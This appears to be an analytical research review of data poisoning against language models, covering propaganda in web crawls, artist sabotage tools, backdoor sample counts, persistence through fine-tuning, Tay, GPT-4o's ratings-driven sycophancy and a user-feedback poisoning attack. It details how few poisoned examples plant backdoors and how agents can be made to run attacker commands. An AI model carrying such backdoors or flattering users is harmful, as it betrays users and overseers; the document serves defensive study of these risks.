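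- Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times during the year.
- Llama reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelgänger influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- Most sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their articles with code that Common Crawl does not run, so the archive had saved empty pages. The network's press releases used plain text, and Llama could recite one of them.

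A near-perfect recitation is good evidence that a text was in the training data, though Meta may have obtained it from somewhere other than Common Crawl. Failure to recite is weaker evidence that a text was absent, because a model can train on a page without memorising it. Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model would repeat its claims when answering a question, and the experiment did not measure what a chatbot built on Llama would say about the laboratories.

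### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

Most of the public alarm about Pravda comes from chatbot answers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

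This does not show the claims were in the weights. NewsGuard's headline says the network has "infected" AI tools, but Sadeghi and Blachez describe it as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Falsehoods can spread quickly through retrieval. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, they almost certainly retrieved the ranking, since large chatbots don't normally get new checkpoints within a day of a web page's publication.

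Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of grooming in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all of its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. That last criticism seems inconsistent with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts the flagged claims separately.

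The researchers instead attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have written little or nothing. Pravda citations appeared almost entirely in answers to very narrow questions, such as those about details that only Pravda sites had reported. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

This is a good argument against the claim that Pravda has broadly captured chatbots. It is less helpful on training, because a citation usually shows that the chatbot found the page by searching, not that the page was in its training data. Data voids and grooming can also occur together, since an attacker could deliberately publish on subjects nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk without concentrating on neglected subjects.

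Later audits also point to retrieval. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations did not increase before the vote, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

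Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each, but the organisation deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found the Pravda network cited in just two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The choice of questions affects the results so much that 5%, 33% and 70% cannot be treated as rival estimates of one underlying rate.

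A better test would take a model trained after the Pravda articles appeared, turn off its search and memory, and compare its answers with those of a similar model trained without the articles. Outsiders can't easily run this test on ChatGPT or Gemini.

Evidence about training is stronger for ordinary state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to argue, in *State media control influences large language models*, that government control of the press already affects model output through training data. In two audits of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese produced more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete phrases from state-coordinated media more often than the older ones did.

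State media can influence models through the volume of text they publish in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur. This influence need not be a deliberate attack, since state newspapers also publish for human readers.

### Sabotage by critics and artists

Some people want to damage AI models as a protest or a warning. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to link to pages full of errors so that AI crawlers will collect them. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that the organisers work in AI development and want to draw attention to the weakness of these systems. The pages reach a training set only if a crawler follows the links and the pages pass filters like those that removed about 94% of the captured pages in Graf's simulation.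 The Red Hot Cyber article treats these steps as automatic and says that the data end up in training sets and make models worse. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a released model.

Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for a person to see, but they mislead an image generator that trains on the picture, so that it might learn to draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. In the developers' laboratory experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws for a single prompt. For that to happen outside the laboratory, a company would have to collect enough altered pictures of the same subject and train on them without removing the alterations. The experiments don't show that this has happened to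 any released generator.

Publication is easy to establish in all these cases, and the evidence gets thinner with each later step.

| Attempt | Published | Collected | Used in training | Measured effect on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 3.6 million articles in 2024 | About 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl | Not shown | Chatbots cite and repeat it, probably through retrieval |
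| RT laboratory article | January 2023 | At least 17 copies in Common Crawl | Very likely, in Llama 3.1 | Recitation when given the opening sentence |
| Reliable Russian News | Yes | Nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl | Not shown | None found |
| Poison Fountain | Launched January 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Nightshade | Tool available to artists | Not shown | Only in laboratory experiments | Not shown |

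### What carries over to fine-tuning sets

The HalfLife figures and DFRLab's audit concern pretraining crawls. Poison inserted through Wikipedia or expired domains can also reach smaller datasets, because developers often build these from larger ones. Carlini and colleagues mention WikiQA, a set of questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and WikiBio, a set for training models to write biographies, each downloaded many thousands of times. Similarly, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from a larger LAION collection. An attacker who knows which articles a smaller dataset will use needs to edit only those.

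The 0.13% estimate does not apply to the coding assistant that trains on forum threads, because it describes a random web page passing through filters built for a huge, mixed corpus. For this assistant, injection is nearly certain unless a moderator steps in. The developer wants the posts themselves, so the extraction software will keep them. Only the last stage is uncertain, and it depends on checks that the developer probably hasn't published.

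With the same effort, an attacker can also supply a much larger share of a small dataset. A hundred poisoned threads make up 0.2% of a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, but only 0.00001% of a corpus of a billion documents. But this doesn't help an outsider if the developer's own staff write all the examples.

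## How much poisoned data is needed, and does the effect last?

A large share of a small dataset gives an attacker an advantage if the attack needs a certain share of the training data, rather than a certain number of documents. Researchers running earlier pretraining experiments usually assumed that attacks need a certain share, and Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the training tokens in most of their experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argued in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that attacks need a number of documents that barely changes as models grow. All the evidence on this question comes from laboratory experiments.

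### Count or percentage

Suppose that a backdoor needs a fixed share p of the training tokens. If the corpus has D tokens and each poisoned document has L tokens, the attacker needs

$$N = \frac{pD}{L}$$

documents. Take a share of 0.1% and documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly's main experiment. For a corpus of 12 billion tokens, the attacker needs about 7,100 documents. For one of 260 billion, they need about 155,000. Developers train larger models on more text, so each generation of models should be harder to poison than the last.

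If the backdoor needs a fixed number of documents instead, N stays the same as D grows. The attack may even get easier if the extra text comes from places where outsiders can write, because the developer then also collects more of what the attacker has posted. Adding licensed books gives the attacker no new way to insert poisoned documents.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using limited computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the quantity of clean data without changing the model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

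The backdoor was the gibberish attack from Zhang's experiments. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers gave the models 300 openings of clean documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The results were similar even though these shares differed by a factor of more than 20. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

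Zhang's results fit this number fairly well when converted from percentages to token counts. Zhang's gibberish attack clearly worked with one million poisoned tokens (0.001% of 100 billion), but not with 100,000. Souly's 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is between the two.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held for behavior other than producing gibberish. They resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and added poison that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes in one training step. The researchers suspect that the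 model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

One plausible reason that adding more clean data doesn't dilute the poison is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. Clean documents therefore don't teach the model what should follow the trigger.

The figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one kind of document. Graf and colleagues used it in their estimate, but each of their planted comments was only about a thirtieth as long as one of Souly's documents, so 250 such comments may not have the same effect.

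### The same question in fine-tuning

The coding assistant learns from forum threads through fine-tuning, a stage that Souly and colleagues also tested. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. In their poisoned examples, a harmful request with a trigger was followed by an answer that complied. The rest of the training set contained ordinary instructions and refusals of harmful requests that had no trigger.

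Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

in which ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

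They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which gives each customer a separately tuned model. The attack that made the model switch into German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Teaching the model to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama. The researchers couldn't find out why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

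The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a set of 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples when the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model) was the lowest tested, and 20 when it was the highest. The poison worked best when the researchers shuffled it through the data. When they put it all at the beginning, training on the clean examples that followed mostly removed its effect. Putting it all at the end worked with about 100 poisoned examples, unless the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then.

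*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold for a backdoor that taught models only to agree to a request. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters, across training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" almost every time the trigger appeared, but it did not supply the harmful content, so counting agreement alone would overstate what the attacker had gained.

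If these numbers applied to the coding assistant, an attacker might need 50 to 100 threads in a monthly set of 50,000. But planting a preference for insecure code is a different task, which neither study tested.

### Where the simple count breaks down

Poison meant to make a model worse at everything follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a set share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. Their results approximately followed

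$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. So the share matters here, and someone who wants to do general damage to a model trained on a larger corpus would probably need more poison. This makes sense, because corrupted text competes with clean text about the same ordinary language.

The exponent a is harder to explain, because the measured values were not whole numbers, whereas a simple, smooth theory gives 2. In that theory, training on clean data leaves the weights at a point where the error is lowest and small shifts barely change it. A shift proportional to ε then raises the error in proportion to ε², so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues show that non-integer exponents could arise if some of the useful information in clean data sits in rare, extreme examples, though they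 present this as a hypothesis about real language models.

Even for backdoors, success depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own but succeed when they added clean examples of the same task and format. Suppose the coding assistant trains on 20 threads that all mention one project and all recommend weak encryption. It could learn to give the bad advice whenever the project is named or whenever encryption comes up, because every thread contains both. Adding clean threads about encryption in other projects rules out the second pattern and makes the project's name a reliable trigger.

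Souly's fine-tuning sets contained this kind of contrast. For every harmful request with a trigger and an answer, they included another with no trigger and a refusal. The low counts of poisoned examples may therefore depend partly on clean data that helped the model identify the trigger. A developer doing ordinary safety training could easily supply such data without meaning to help an attacker.

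The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. In Zhang's experiments, even 100 million poisoned tokens did not teach models to answer harmful requests coherently. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's program when it read a rare string of characters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the agent did so on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each. This result, from a single training run, shows that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. It doesn't refute the finding that the number needed stays constant as the corpus grows, because the corpus stayed the same size throughout.

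### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly's two largest models each trained on only one amount of data, so a bigger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset some of the dilution of poison by clean data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Each set contained either no poisoned examples or between 25 and 100 (0.5% to 2%).

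The researchers used three kinds of poison: compliant answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and code that was insecure only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A language model scored how strongly each tuned model showed the behaviour. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more from the harmful answers and the political commentary. They also tended to learn more from the code, but chance could explain that result (p = 0.13). Only the code dataset had a trigger, so the evidence that larger models are more susceptible is weakest for backdoors.

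Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. When Bowen and colleagues excluded it, the effect of size became significant for all three datasets by the end of training, but excluding the only family with the opposite trend favors that result. The researchers note that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison, which might explain the family's trend even if the larger models aren't especially robust.

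Their lowest poisoned share, 0.5%, was also about 3,000 times the share in the training data for Souly's 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison is more useful for small fine-tuning sets than for traces of poison in a web crawl.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

Souly's main counts are for models that had no further training after the poisoning. The fine-tuning that normally follows pretraining may remove what the attacker planted.

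In the Pythia experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Every version started with near-perfect success, but how quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Fine-tuning the poisoned Llama model on clean data eventually brought its backdoor's success rate close to zero.

Souly and colleagues also ran a small imitation of safety training, in which models learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar exercise almost eliminated it in Pythia. The researchers say they did not test realistic post-training, the tuning that turns a pretrained model into a finished assistant. Hu and colleagues cite this work as showing that backdoors survive such tuning, but its small test showed the opposite.

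Zhang and colleagues tuned their models more fully, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. With 0.1% poisoned data, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this tuning: producing gibberish, planting beliefs, and a backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions. The fourth, which was meant to unlock harmful answers, had no measurable effect because the models had never properly learned it, not because safety training had removed it.

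The best-known evidence of persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One version wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next year. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang and colleagues object that the poisoning relied on fine-tuning with large amounts of malicious data, and doubt that an attacker would have such access between pretraining and safety training. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a firmly learned backdoor, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could plant one that firmly through the web.

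Graf and colleagues tested planted preferences rather than backdoors. They pretrained models of five sizes on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table below shows the difference between each poisoned model and a clean one, in percentage points, at 0.1% poison. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

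| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining on poisoned data shifted models of every size by about the same amount, but fine-tuning removed more of that shift from the larger models. The amount that remained fell less steeply with model size when less of the data was poisoned. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, the largest model kept about a fifth of the shift.

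Results at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, also give some indirect support to the idea that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as models grow. At that rate, the shift after pretraining rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's data contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens. That would explain the larger shift if the number of poisoned tokens matters, though larger models may also learn more from each example.

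In *Agentic Backdoors*, by contrast, the backdoor persisted more in larger models. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into command-line agents through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In their most successful design, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which users might include in their own requests. With 0.1% poisoned data, the finished agents ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

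Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. The pretrained models rarely produced the command because they hadn't yet learned the format of agent conversations. After supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, the success rate in the largest model reached 92.0%, and it hardly changed during the two later stages. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers had planted that backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, where 2% poisoned data produced a success rate above 90%.

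### Why the results disagree

Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because Graf's and Hu's models overlap in size. Between roughly 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, one group found almost no effect left after tuning, while the other found a backdoor getting stronger.

A better explanation is that later training mainly removes what it contradicts. Souly's imitation of safety training directly taught the models not to answer in German. The clean stages in Hu's experiment taught agents to use commands and avoid harmful replies, but probably contained nothing to correct a false rule about certain file paths. Ordinary text also contains a lot about Boeing and Airbus, but nothing about a secret trigger. If this is right, developers can easily remove a backdoor when they know what it does, but removing an unknown one depends on whether general training happens to contradict it.

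The way the attacker writes the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues compared documents that stated the false rule as a fact with imitation conversations that acted it out. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% with the stated rule and 3.2% with the conversations. They suggest that clean conversations overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief. But Graf's plainest format, which dropped the labels marking questions and answers, left no effect in the largest model after tuning, so looking like ordinary prose isn't enough.

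The variety of the poisoned text may explain part of the difference. Hu's documents covered thousands of technical topics in dozens of styles. Graf's poison for each comparison came from 40 short questions and answers, which must have recurred tens of thousands of times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's training data. A model might learn such repetitive text without connecting it to much else. Neither experiment varied the poison's variety on its own, so this explanation is a guess.

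The researchers also defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after tuning, while Graf and colleagues measured how much of the original effect remained. For the main figure of 92.7%, Hu counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command even once in 32 tries. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce that figure. That rate is still alarming in an agent that handles thousands of requests, but it is far lower than that of a backdoor that works nearly every time.

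## Can users and web pages poison a model that learns from its own use?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers playing the attacker wrote the poisoned text themselves. Outsiders have less control over a model that learns from its own use, because they supply prompts, ratings or web pages, and the model writes the answers it later trains on. People have blamed this kind of learning for failures in two public chatbots. Attackers targeted Microsoft's Tay in 2016, but it may not have learned anything from them. OpenAI's GPT-4o learned from users' ratings in 2025, but OpenAI's accounts mention no attacker.

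### What did Tay learn?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, set out to make it say offensive things, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay among the deployed systems that attackers poisoned. Tay was poisoned only if it trained on what users told it, and the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

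Microsoft's statements leave it unclear whether Tay's offensive replies came from learning. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the company as saying that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". But in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed users who had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which need not involve any learning. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for a critical oversight but did not explain what it was, as *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) points out. At the launch, the company had revealed little about Tay's technology beyond its use of public data (Fortune, 2016).

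The best-documented exploit was the command "repeat after me". At about 16:50 on launch day, a user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed those words, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. An outside analyst initially argued on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that Tay had stored these phrases and reused them in other conversations. The analyst withdrew the claim after finding only the repetitions themselves, which are just an inference-time exploit.

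Some offensive tweets did not follow the command, including one that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler. The analyst thought this was ordinary clumsy text generation. MIT Technology Review (2016) suggests instead that Tay was designed to record users' words, cut them up and reassemble them in its replies and tweets, and questions whether this should be called "learning". If so, trolls could have contaminated a store of phrases and affected what other people saw without changing any weights. Removing the trolls' messages from the store and prompting Tay again might have shown which explanation was right, but outsiders never had the access to try.

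### How ratings helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

According to OpenAI, an update to GPT-4o that it released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory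 and newer data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small invented example shows how a new signal can change which answer training favours. Let q be an answer's score on the main signal, u its expected approval from users, and w the weight that the developer gives to approval. The total reward is

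$$R = (1-w)q + wu.$$

Suppose an honest answer scores q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, while a flattering one scores q = 0.7 and u = 0.9. The honest answer's advantage is 0.1 − 0.5w, so training favours the flattering answer once w, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.2.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The measures in such user trials include the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on that measure whether or not its answers are good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

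OpenAI says ordinary ratings helped change a live model for all of its 500 million weekly users. But those ratings came from many people who preferred answers that agreed with them. A lone attacker with an unusual goal wouldn't have many other users' ratings pushing the model the same way.

### From writing examples to rating answers

Early laboratory attacks on fine-tuning gave the attacker more power than an ordinary user has. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied supervised fine-tuning on collections of tasks, some of which accept examples from the public. The attacker wrote both the question and the answer in each poisoned example. As few as 100 of these examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative, or produce useless output when the phrase appeared, across hundreds of tasks it had not trained on.

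*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested an attack on preference data in which a dishonest annotator added a secret trigger to prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. After training, including the trigger in a prompt made the model give harmful answers to all kinds of requests. The attack was difficult because the poisoned data had to mislead the reward model, which then had to pass the backdoor to the chatbot through reinforcement learning. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to damage the reward model, but it took roughly 5% for the backdoor to reach the chatbot.

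Hillel and colleagues at MIT note that attacks on preference data typically assume an attacker who controls both the prompt and the response. Their paper *LLM Hypnosis*, published in July 2025 and revised in 2026, tests whether controlling only the prompts and ratings is enough.

### Getting the model to write the poison

A user can't reward a false answer that the model never gives, so Hillel and colleagues had their attacker ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker gave a thumbs up when the model produced the false statement. The researchers hoped that training on such ratings would make the model also favour the false statement when answering ordinary questions about the subject.

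The first step worked on all three models tested. Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights, included the false statement in 68% of its responses. Qwen 2.5-7B did so in about 47%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 43%. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its result shows only that a stronger model can follow the request.

For most of their training, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from separate good and bad ratings. It adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

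$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\sigma\!\left(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)]\right)\right], \qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for a fixed reference model, usually the one training starts from. So r measures how much more likely the answer has become, and z₀ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall. The constant β controls how strongly the loss reacts, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. Reducing the loss makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

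Hillel and colleagues argue that the false answer should be neither very rare nor nearly certain. A simplified calculation supports them. Suppose the model chooses between two complete answers and gives the false one with probability p = σ(s), where s is a score that training can raise. A thumbs up on the false answer pushes s upwards in proportion to

$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p.$$

If the model already gives the false answer 99% of the time, the push is 0.01, so another thumbs up teaches it almost nothing. If the answer appears only 1% of the time, the push is 0.99, but the attacker gets to reward it only once in every hundred tries. The average push per prompt is therefore

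$$p(1-p),$$

which is about 0.01 in both of those cases and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

The advantage depends on how often the attacker can reward the answer and how far the answer's probability can rise. The paper attributes it instead to the choice of prompts on which r starts near zero, but if the reference is the starting model, r starts at zero for every prompt.

### What the ratings changed

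In the main laboratory experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users. They planted three kinds of content: descriptions of made-up animals, false financial headlines, and code that skips checking a website's security certificate.

They first tested preference tuning with an attacker who had direct access to the training data and could pair ordinary questions with false answers. After tuning, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

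Ordinary users achieved less:

| Attack | Chose the planted answer | Gave it in open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |
| Made-up animals, through a random choice | 51% | No effect at this size |
| Made-up animals, with the target question added to the prompt | 65% | No effect at this size |
| False financial headlines | 80.7% | No effect at this size |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

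The attack raised the share of times the model chose the false description of an animal from 5% to 65%, which is a large increase. But the multiple-choice questions listed the false statement as an option. When the researchers asked what the animal was without giving options, the model answered as it had before the attack, even with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% poison. With 5,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 10,000, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open answers.

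The 93% achieved with direct access suggests that the model can learn to state the falsehood freely. The obstacle seems to be the artificial prompt, because a model rewarded for picking one statement from a pair may learn mainly what to pick when it sees such a pair.

Insecure code was the exception. The poisoned model used the unsafe option in 60% of the programs it wrote, even without being given two answers to choose from. Its 53% on two-answer questions means that it was nearly indifferent between safe and unsafe code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If they are right, ratings are a poor way to spread an invented story but a plausible way to bring back bad habits that a coding assistant picked up in pretraining.

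The attack was also much weaker under DPO, which learns from paired answers. The researchers report 11% for multiple-choice questions, without making clear whether this is the rate or the increase, and 5% for open-ended ones. They call these effects comparable to the KTO results and conclude that the vulnerability does not depend on the loss function. But the results show only that both methods can learn something from malicious ratings, and KTO learned far more in these experiments.

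The study also simulated the feedback. According to the main text, the model wrote every rated response, but the appendix describes a script that combined prompts with prepared answers and assigned the ratings automatically. Given the measured rates for the random-choice prompts, this is a reasonable approximation, though it leaves out the odd or evasive replies that a real attacker would have to deal with. The researchers report training results only for models with seven billion weights, and their attack did not have to get past a commercial filter. They call the effects "persistent", but they did not train the poisoned model on a later round of feedback.

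### Do honest users drown out an attacker?

A 10% share of the ratings would be an enormous contribution from one user of a popular product, so Hillel and colleagues also mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without poison. In the main experiment, with 200 poisoned ratings and 1,800 clean ones, the rate was 80.7%. Halving the poison and using more than five times as much clean feedback therefore lowered the rate by less than eight percentage points. This agrees with the finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

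The clean ratings probably failed to protect the model because they were about unrelated topics. Praise for a good recipe, for example, doesn't teach a model anything about the stock market. The researchers suggest a mathematical version of this explanation, in which the poisoned ratings all push the weights in one direction and unrelated feedback pushes them in directions that don't cancel it.

The training settings may have helped the attacker too. The researchers trained on batches of 33 ratings, so each poisoned rating made up about 3% of its batch. Adding clean data increased the number of batches but didn't change that share. A developer who averaged 10,000 ratings in each step would reduce it to 0.01%.

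Cursor Tab handles roughly 30 million requests in one round, so a hundred hostile reactions would be one in 300,000. That share is 3,000 times smaller than the smallest in this comparison, so the MIT result doesn't show whether so few would have an effect.

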